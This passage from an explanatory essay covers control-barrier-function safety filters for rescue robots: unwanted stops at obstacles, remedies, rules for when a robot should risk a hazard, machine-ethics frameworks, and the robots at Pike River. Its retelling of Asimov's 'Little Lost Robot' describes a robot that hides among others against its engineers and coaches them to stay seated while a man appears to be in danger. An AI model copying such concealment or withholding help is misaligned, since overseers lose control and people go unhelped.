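minimise |u|² + kw² subject to dV/dt ≤ −γV + w and dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The first condition requires V to fall, so that the robot makes progress toward the goal. The variable w relaxes this requirement, and k sets the penalty for doing so. Without w, the two conditions could contradict each other near a hazard and leave the program with no solution. Only the goal condition can be relaxed, so avoiding the hazard always takes priority over reaching the goal, however large k is.

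### A disc and a wall

In this invented example, distances are in metres and times in seconds. The hazard is a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. A person is standing at (3,0), and the robot starts on the opposite side, at (−3,0). Its controller proposes a velocity equal to the vector from the robot to the person, and α is 1.

At the start, the controller proposes 6 m/s straight ahead and the filter reduces this to 2 m/s. The robot slows down as it approaches the disc, and after t seconds it is 2e^(−t) metres from the edge. It converges to (−1,0), where the controller proposes 4 m/s straight into the disc. The filter reduces this velocity to zero because it has no sideways component.

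The version with a relaxed goal condition also stops there. If V is half the squared distance to the person and γ is 1, then V is 8 at (−1,0), and the goal condition requires V to fall at a rate of 8. The robot can't reduce V without entering the disc, so w relaxes the requirement by the full 8 and the command is zero, whether k is one or a million.

It matters a great deal what happens to a robot slightly to one side of this point. Suppose it is on the edge of the disc, at an angle φ from (−1,0) as seen from the centre. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the disc and leaves the part along the edge. A short calculation gives

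dφ/dt = 3 sin φ,

so a small displacement grows and the robot slides round the disc. If it starts a millimetre off the axis, it takes about 2.6 seconds to come clear of the disc and head directly for the person. If it starts ten centimetres off, it takes 1.1 seconds. A real robot is never exactly on the axis, so the disc will delay it without stopping it for good.

Now replace the disc with a flat-faced slab that extends from x = −1 to x = 1 and five metres to either side, with slightly rounded corners. When the robot is in front of the flat face at height y, the controller's sideways command is −y, and the filter leaves it alone. Therefore

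dy/dt = −y,

and any displacement shrinks. Even a robot that starts at y = 4.9, ten centimetres from the end of the slab, moves away from the end and towards the middle, where it stays stuck. The person is on the other side of an obstacle that the robot could have driven round.

### A theorem about unwanted stops

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved when such a stop attracts nearby robots. Their theorem covers the design with the relaxed goal condition. It assumes that the robot's velocity equals the command and that V is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. At a stopping point x* on the edge, the gradients of V and h point the same way, so that ∇V = c∇h for some number c that is not negative. The stop is asymptotically stable, which means that every robot starting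 close enough ends up there, if

H_V(x*) − cH_h(x*) > 0,

where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives, and ">0" means that the matrix is positive definite.

The condition roughly compares the curvature of the goal function with that of the hazard. In the example, c is 4 at (−1,0). The sideways second derivative of V is 1, and that of h is 1 for the disc and 0 for the flat slab, so the sideways entry is 1 − 4 = −3 for the disc and 1 − 0 = 1 for the slab. These are the rates calculated above with the signs reversed. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so the fact that the disc doesn't meet it does not by itself prove that the robot slides round.

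A disc can also trap a robot. In the simulation by Reis and colleagues, a disc of radius 1.5 lies between the robot and a goal directly below it, and V penalises sideways distance six times as heavily as vertical distance. A robot pushed to one side returns to the centre line before it can get round the disc, and it stops at the top. This happened even to a robot that started at (4,4), well away from the disc.

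This simulation does not satisfy the condition as written. With the paper's numbers, the matrix has 3 in the sideways direction but −2 in the direction facing the hazard, so it isn't positive definite. But the proof uses only the sideways directions, because the barrier condition already handles the other one. So the conclusion about the simulation is sound, and the theorem covers more cases than its wording suggests.

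The filter without a goal condition also creates stops. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that these stops can occur only on the edge of the hazard, and that their positions don't depend on α or on which barrier function describes the hazard. A designer therefore can't remove a stop by adjusting α to let the robot approach the hazard faster.

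They also counted the stops for a robot that moves in a plane and has its goal outside the hazard. A bounded hazard always has an odd number of stops, so there is at least one. If the number is 2l − 1, l of them are saddle points, which a robot can reach only from exceptional starting positions. The disc in the example has one stop, a saddle. The slab has three, with the stable one in the middle of the near face and a saddle at each near corner, where the robot is balanced between going round and sliding back.

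*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a filter with a flat-edged constraint creates unwanted stops, and others under which the robot reaches its goal from any starting point. It also identifies cases where the robot moves away without limit.

### Thirty-nine stops in 300 flights

Unwanted stops show up in tests of recent systems. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) put a safety filter on a four-rotor drone and simulated 300 flights through random arrangements of spheres and cylinders. The drone had to fly six metres to its goal. It arrived in 88 of 100 flights with 12 obstacles, 84 of 100 with 20, and 89 of 100 with 28. It never hit anything, but in the other 39 flights it stopped at the edge of an obstacle and stayed there.

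Liu and colleagues kept only obstacle arrangements that left a feasible path even with a safety margin added around the obstacles, so the drone had a way through in all 39 flights where it stopped. If a person had been waiting at the goal, the filter would have kept its safety guarantee in all 300 flights, but the drone would have failed to reach the person in 13% of them. The trials had no rescue deadline, so some of the 261 successful flights might also have been too slow.

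Liu and colleagues also flew a real drone three times among nine cylinders, and it reached the goal area each time. A drone with a 13% stop rate would succeed three times in a row about two-thirds of the time, so these flights give little evidence of how often a real drone would get stuck.

A robot can also fail without stopping. Xue and Figueroa (2025), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, describe robots that keep moving back and forth or in circles near an obstacle and never get away from it. In Asimov's "Runaround", a robot sent to fetch selenium on Mercury circles the selenium pool at the distance where its drive to obey a casually worded order equals its strengthened drive to protect itself. A barrier filter does not weigh reaching the goal against avoiding the hazard, so the robot can come right up to the edge but will not cross it, however urgently someone on the other side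 needs help.

### Remedies and what they cost

A path planner that searches the whole map can avoid many of these stops. The shortest safe route around the disc from (−3,0) to the person is 6.34 metres, only 34 centimetres longer than the straight line, and the robot would cover it in 3.2 seconds at 2 m/s. The filtered robot on the axis takes almost as long, 3.0 seconds, just to get within ten centimetres of the edge. The planner should therefore run before the robot sets off, because waiting until it stalls could use up all the time available.

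Wei, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors*, combine a planner with a barrier. The planner finds a route to the goal. Their software then builds overlapping obstacle-free regions along the next stretch of the route and merges them into a corridor that bends around any obstacles ahead. The barrier keeps the robot inside this corridor. They tested the method in simulation and on a ground vehicle, which drove through narrow passages and past obstacles missing from its original map.

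Their guarantee holds only if the corridor remains valid until the next update and the obstacle data leave out nothing that matters. Planning may also be too slow when obstacles move. Xue and Figueroa note that planners that search a whole map can't update fast enough for real-time use when obstacles depart from their predicted paths.

Their own remedy is to make the robot move sideways when an obstacle blocks the direct line to the goal. The filter must choose a command that moves the robot along the obstacle's edge at or above a minimum speed. To choose a direction, the software traces several paths along the edge and picks the one that gets closest to the goal. *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) combines this method with predictions of how obstacles will move.

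Xue and Figueroa tried this on a real wheeled robot, with five runs for each task. In one task a person kept stepping into the robot's path, and in the other the robot had to escape a C-shaped cluster of obstacles. With the plain filter, the robot never reached its goal in either task. With forced sideways motion, it always got past the person. It escaped the C-shape in every run with one version of the method and in 80% of runs with another. There were no collisions.

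The improvement is large, but even five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The extra condition leaves fewer commands to choose from, and there may be none if the required sideways speed is too high. Xue and Figueroa also report abrupt movements. They do not claim that the method can find a way through a maze, and they exclude tight passages where the robot's exact shape matters.

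Other remedies change one of the two functions. Reis and colleagues rotate V as the robot nears the hazard, so that the gradients of V and h never line up on the edge, and prove that this leaves no stopping points there. The method needs a V that changes when it rotates, so a designer would have to replace the round V in the disc example with an elongated one. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the possible stopping points for a broad class of robots and also proposes a modified program.

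A reshaped barrier has to change what counts as safe, because a different formula for the same hazard leaves a plain filter stopping the robot in the same places. *SC3BF* (2026) does this for moving obstacles with a barrier that depends on velocity as well as position and permits more direct approaches when the robot is still far away. In simulations at three obstacle counts, the robot reached its goal in 92%, 67% and 27% of runs, compared with 84%, 48% and 17% for an earlier barrier of this type. The success rate improved at every obstacle count, but almost three in four runs still failed in the hardest setting.

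Designers can also leave the filter unchanged and train the controller that feeds it. In a test with one disc-shaped hazard, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) started with a controller that sent some simulated robots to a stable stop. After training, all of them reached the goal. One unstable stop apparently remained, which is the best a linear controller can achieve around a disc. But Mestres and colleagues give an example of a dented hazard where a stable stop remains whichever stabilising controller the designer uses.

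### When there is no way round

None of these remedies helps if every safe route is closed or too long. Suppose the robot has stopped at (−1,0), can drive at 2 m/s and has four seconds left to reach the person. The third hazard in the table is the slab extended infinitely in both directions.

| Hazard | Shortest safe route | Travel time | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 4.7 m | 2.4 s | Open |
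| Slab | 12.4 m | 6.2 s | Blocked |
| Endless wall | None | Never arrives | Blocked |

The filter's command is zero in all three cases because it depends only on the proposed command and on the distance and direction of the nearest edge, which are the same each time. If the deadline were seven seconds, the rescue would be possible with the slab too, but the filter's command would still be zero.

Forcing the robot to move sideways gets it around the disc in time, but with the slab it reaches the person too late. Beside the endless wall, the robot keeps moving even though there is no way around, and it may leave the place where it could at least call out a warning.

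Xue and Figueroa argue that a trustworthy controller should either guarantee that it avoids collisions or report that it has no safe action. Such a report would reveal a conflict with the motor limits but not a blocked rescue. Standing still at (−1,0) is a safe action, so the filter's problem has a solution and the software reports no error. The robot needs a separate check of whether it can complete the shortest safe route in the time left. If it can't, it can immediately alert someone who might reach the person another way.

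## Hazards that a robot might survive

A safety filter stops the robot both at the edge of a hole and at the edge of a patch of hot floor. Stopping at the hole doesn't reduce the person's chance of rescue, because a robot that falls in can't reach anyone. But the robot might get across the hot floor with damaged tyres, so stopping there may prevent a rescue.

A hole ends the rescue at once, but heat, radiation and corrosive gas usually take time to disable a robot. Whether they end the rescue depends on how long the robot has to stay in them. Suppose that a robot drives at half a metre per second and its electronics fail after 60 seconds in a burning corridor. It can travel 30 metres before it fails, so the fire would damage it on the way to a person 20 metres away but stop it before it reached someone 40 metres away. If the robot also has to lead the person back out the same way, it can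 go only 15 metres in.

A designer can represent this in a model with an extra variable that records the accumulated damage. The ban on entering the hazard then gives way to a weaker requirement:

(robot working) U (person reached).

This requirement allows the robot to burn out once it reaches the person, which is acceptable if its arrival is enough to save them. As with the other "until" requirements, the designer has to add a separate requirement that the person is still unharmed when the robot arrives. A model checker could prove that both requirements hold for anyone within 30 metres who is safe for the next minute, as long as the fire is no hotter than the model assumes.

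### "Little Lost Robot"

The robots in Isaac Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) face such a hazard. At a research station in space, people work near gamma radiation that is harmless to them for short periods but ruins a robot's brain. Robots with the full First Law keep rushing in to pull them out, so the station orders a few robots whose First Law lacks the inaction clause. An angry engineer tells one of these to lose itself, and it hides among 62 ordinary robots that look identical to it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin has to find it.

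In one test, a weight falls towards a seated man, and the robots all jump up to save him. Calvin then repeats the test after telling them that electric cables between them and the man will kill any robot that tries to cross. None of them moves. One robot explains that it would have died on the way, so the weight would have crushed the man anyway, and it could not have saved another person who might come to harm some day. The missing robot had given the others this argument.

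The argument doesn't conflict with Asimov's ranking of human safety above a robot's own survival, because a robot that set off would save nobody. The point about later rescues doesn't rely on self-preservation either, since the only reason to preserve the robot is that it may save people.

A robot that overestimates a hazard abandons people it could reach. Calvin finally tells the robots that gamma rays lie between them and the man, although the rays are harmless infrared. The 62 ordinary robots can't tell the difference and stay seated, so they would have let the man die. The missing robot has learned at the station to tell the two apart. It expects all the others to get up, so it gets up too and gives itself away.

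### When a crossing is worth the risk

The robots in the story expected certain destruction, but a robot might have some chance of surviving a hazard. In one invented example, crossing the hazard succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise destroys the robot before it arrives. A detour is safe, but the robot arrives in time with probability only 0.3. If only this person matters, the robot should cross.

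Now suppose that an intact robot could later save another person with probability q. The expected numbers of people saved are

crossing: 0.6 + 0.6q
detour: 0.3 + q.

Crossing saves more people in expectation only when q is below 0.75. More generally, if crossing saves the person with probability a, the detour does so with probability b, and crossing costs the robot with probability L, the robot should cross when

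q < (a − b)/L.

The table applies this to four hazards. The last column covers a blocked rescue, where the alternative is to stay out.

| Hazard | Chance of saving the person | Chance of losing the robot | Cross, if the detour's chance is 0.3 | Cross, if there is no detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 0 | 1 | Never | Never |
| Severe fire | 0.2 | 0.8 | Never | If q is below 0.25 |
| Fire in the example | 0.6 | 0.4 | If q is below 0.75 | Always |
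| Radiation that disables the robot after it arrives | 1 | 1 | If q is below 0.7 | If q is below 1 |

The threshold is sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of crossing the fire. In the example, if the true chance is 0.45 instead of 0.6, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.27. A robot that measures the temperature before it sets off may therefore decide better, provided the measurement is quick.

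q should count only people whom nobody else would save. If a second robot is waiting at the door, q is close to zero, and the first robot can take more risks. After an earthquake, a single robot might be expected to save several more people. If q is the expected number of later rescues, it can then exceed 1, and a robot following the rule would stand by while someone dies whom it could certainly have saved.

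Many people would object to a robot that leaves someone in a fire to preserve itself for later rescues. That person is in danger now, the later rescues are only forecast, and a robot that always saved itself for later might never rescue anybody. A designer could let later rescues count only when the crossing is nearly hopeless. This would save fewer people in expectation, at least if the forecasts are good, but it would stop a robot from abandoning someone within easy reach because of a speculative value of q.

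### The burning room

The example assumes that the robot is valuable only for later rescues. Its owner may also care about it for other reasons, and the robot may not know how much. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) study this in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, using a problem they call Burning Room. The robot in that problem fetches an object rather than a person, although they mention a beloved pet as one thing that might be worth the risk.

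A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route leads through it, and the robot has a 70% chance of being destroyed. The long route avoids the fire, but if the room is burning, the object has a 5% chance of burning before the robot gets there. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. It can ask, for a small penalty.

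The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which actions have outcomes with known probabilities and the robot can't observe every fact that matters. Bringing the object to safety by the short route earns 10 points, bringing it by the long route earns 6, and losing it subtracts 10. Losing the robot subtracts 20 points if the person cares more about the robot and 5 if they care more about the object. Asking subtracts half a point.

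Abel and colleagues propose reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, as a framework for machine ethics. For this problem, they calculated the expected scores of three fixed policies instead of training an agent. The scores shown here omit the small discount they apply to later rewards.

| Situation | Short route | Long route | Ask if there is a fire, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
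| Fire, person prefers the robot | −11 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Fire, person prefers the object | 6.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| No fire | 10 | 6 | 10 |

They conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire and otherwise take the short route.

The two scores for the short route through the fire are based on different assumptions about the hazard. The −11 is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10, which assumes the object reaches safety only if the robot survives. The 6.5 is 0.7 × (−5) + 10, which assumes the object reaches safety even if the robot burns. Applying each assumption to both rows gives the following scores.

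| Effect of the fire | Person prefers the robot | Person prefers the object |
|---|---|---|
| It stops the robot before delivery | −11 | −0.5 |
| It destroys the robot after delivery | −4 | 6.5 |

If the fire stops the robot, the long route is better whatever the person prefers, so the robot has no reason to ask. The person's answer can change the robot's choice only if the robot can deliver the object before the fire destroys it.

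Even then, asking isn't always best. In the published figures, asking always takes 0.5 points off the score and adds 0.8 if the person prefers the object, so it is worthwhile only if the robot considers that preference more than 62.5% likely. However, the published score of 5.7 for the long route omits the penalty for cases in which the object burns. With the penalty included, the long route scores 5.2, and asking is worthwhile above about 38%.

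A rescue robot shouldn't need to ask an operator whether a person matters more than a machine, though it might be useful to ask whether another robot is closer. In Burning Room, waiting for an answer doesn't make the object more likely to burn, but a person in a real fire might not survive the wait.

### Agents that learn a duty to rescue

Burning Room puts everything into one score, whereas *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) gives a learning agent explicit duties that override its rewards. The agent delivers packages on a grid where a narrow bridge connects two shores. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they eventually drown unless the agent pulls them out from a neighbouring square. If the agent moves onto an occupied bridge square, it pushes the person there into the water.

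The example's two rules are that the agent should wait if someone is on the bridge and rescue anyone who is drowning. The rescue takes priority when the agent can't do both. At each step, a "moral shield" removes every action that doesn't fit the duties in force, and the agent chooses among the rest. This shield can force the agent to move, unlike a filter that stops it at a hazard, because standing still isn't a step towards the drowning person. This works only because somebody has specified in advance, for every state, which moves begin a rescue.

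The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge", either a human or a program. When the agent violates a duty, the judge tells it what it should have done and why, and the agent updates its rules. The agent therefore has to neglect a person in danger before it learns to rescue people, which is tolerable only in a simulation.

Under the paper's definitions, the duty to rescue lapses when no available move could begin a rescue. This is reasonable when the hazard is a hole the robot cannot cross. But the rules contain no probabilities, so a crossing that works one time in a hundred must either count fully as a way to rescue someone or not count at all. If two duties conflict and neither has priority, the agent picks one at random. If it picks again at every step, it could dither, as robot A did in the 2014 trials.

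Baum and colleagues present only the design. Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), describes the first implementation, in which a program served as the judge. In initial simulations, the agent learned its duties from the feedback and behaved accordingly, although the experiments also revealed limitations.

The hardest case on this grid is one where a bystander on the bridge blocks the agent's way to someone in the water. An agent that ranks rescue first pushes the bystander in, which Dargasz considers arguably justifiable. But the bystander can't get out of the water unaided either, so unless the agent can reach both in time, it saves one person at the expense of the other. The thesis discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem, and considers ranking reasons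 by expected outcomes in future work.

Neither rule protects the agent itself. A designer could add a rule against entering fire and rank it below the rescue, but the agent would then enter any fire that it had even a slight chance of crossing.

### Planning when moral theories disagree

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) combines probabilities with several moral theories. Its planner uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of judging a decision from the viewpoint of each way it might turn out. An outcome counts against a plan if another plan could have led to a better outcome and had better prospects when the decision was made, so bad luck alone doesn't count. The planner picks the plan with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is based on the probability of outcomes that count against that plan.

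In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and can either wait for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. When their lives ranked equally, the planner chose theft, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raised this to 0.237 but didn't change the choice. When Carla's life ranked first, Hal had to wait. The problem had 286 combinations of state and time, and each run took under 80 milliseconds on a laptop. Kolker and colleagues expect the computing time to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

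Suppose the robot must choose between crossing the hazard and taking a detour. It weighs two theories of equal rank, one that values the person's life and one that values an intact robot. Crossing fails with probability 0.4, and that failure counts against crossing because the detour would have kept the robot intact. The detour fails with probability 0.7, and that failure counts against the detour because crossing offered the person better odds. On these figures, the robot should cross.

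The formula Kolker and colleagues print gives the opposite answer. For each outcome of a plan, it counts the better outcomes of the other plan. Both outcomes of the detour leave the robot intact, so the failed crossing counts twice, and crossing scores 0.8 while the detour scores 0.7. They describe the formula as equivalent to adding up the probabilities for each theory, but the two methods differ here. If the person's life ranks above the robot, losing the robot no longer counts against crossing, and the robot crosses under either method.

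### Pike River

The *Commission's Report* of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy describes a methane explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand on the afternoon of 19 November 2010. Two men escaped through the access tunnel, which ran 2.3 kilometres through stone, and another 29 died. Rescuers had to decide whether to send robots where they could not safely send people.

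Methane can explode when it makes up 5% to 15% of the air. After the first explosion at the Pike River coal mine, the ventilation had failed, the coal was still releasing gas, a fire might have been burning, and every gas sensor underground had stopped reporting. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy explains that most gas samples came from a ventilation shaft, where fresh air probably diluted them, so concentrations deeper in the mine could have been twice as high or more. On 24 November, gas from a new borehole indicated an ignition source, and the experts concluded that rescue teams could not safely enter. The mine exploded again at 2:37 that afternoon. The Commission found that rescuers never had a safe opportunity to enter.

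The New Zealand Army supplied robots, which nobody had planned to use in an underground coal mine. The first entered the tunnel on 23 November with gas sensors and failed after 550 metres, probably because of water. A second sent back sound and pictures on 24 November and failed at 800 metres. The first robot then regained power and reached 1,050 metres before losing power again. On the night of 25–26 November, a robot from Australia's Water Corporation reached 1,570 metres, where it came to a loader that one of the survivors had abandoned. It turned back after confirming that the air in the tunnel was normal.

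These robots were sent to find out whether people could enter, and none was equipped to bring a miner out. Gas kept the rescuers outside, but water probably stopped the first robot. International Coal News, a trade outlet, said that the risk assessments had apparently not ensured that the robot was waterproof, although the mine used high-pressure water to cut coal.

### Whether the robot is expendable

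Sending a robot avoids risking more lives when a second explosion may follow, as Price wrote for the same outlet. The Commission mentions the Raspadskaya mine in Siberia, where a second explosion killed 19 rescuers in 2010, about four hours after the first. The price of a robot hardly matters compared with a rescuer's life, and the calculation for the crossing and the detour doesn't include it.

But sending a robot can endanger other people. International Coal News reported scientific criticism that the Pike River machines were neither flameproof nor "intrinsically safe", meaning unable to ignite gas. Such a robot could set off the explosion that the rescuers fear. In the invented example, suppose that crossing also has a 10% chance of causing an explosion that kills two other people who would otherwise survive. The expected loss is 0.2 lives, which lowers the threshold for q from 0.75 to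 0.25.

A broken robot can also obstruct rescuers, as a loader could have at Pike River. A mines rescue manager told the Commission that a team would ideally have driven about 1,600 metres into the tunnel, to the loader, and then moved it if possible. Price's *Roof fall investigations at Pike River* reports that a Water Corporation inspection vehicle later got stuck in the same tunnel. According to Scoop's *Further Robots Recovered*, crews recovered a 290-kilogram army robot and a 1,200-kilogram Water Corporation robot, both about 950 metres in. No rescue team entered in the days after the first explosion, so the army robots that failed then did not delay a rescue.

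Finally, the robot may be needed again. When the first army robot failed, the rescuers considered bringing more advanced machines from Western Australia and the United States. The Water Corporation's robot went in only after the second explosion. Until a replacement arrives, q is higher for the robots that still work. However, a robot that has stopped may work again, as the first one did when it regained power and went another 500 metres.

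Human rescuers carry breathing apparatus that lasts four hours. They allow a third of that time for the search, a third for getting out and a third as a reserve. By the same rule, the robot in the burning corridor would turn back after 20 seconds, 10 metres in. This is sensible if the robot is scouting and has found nobody. If it can see a person 20 metres in who only needs to be warned to turn back, it should also use the reserve and the time for its own return, unless losing the robot would probably lead to another death.
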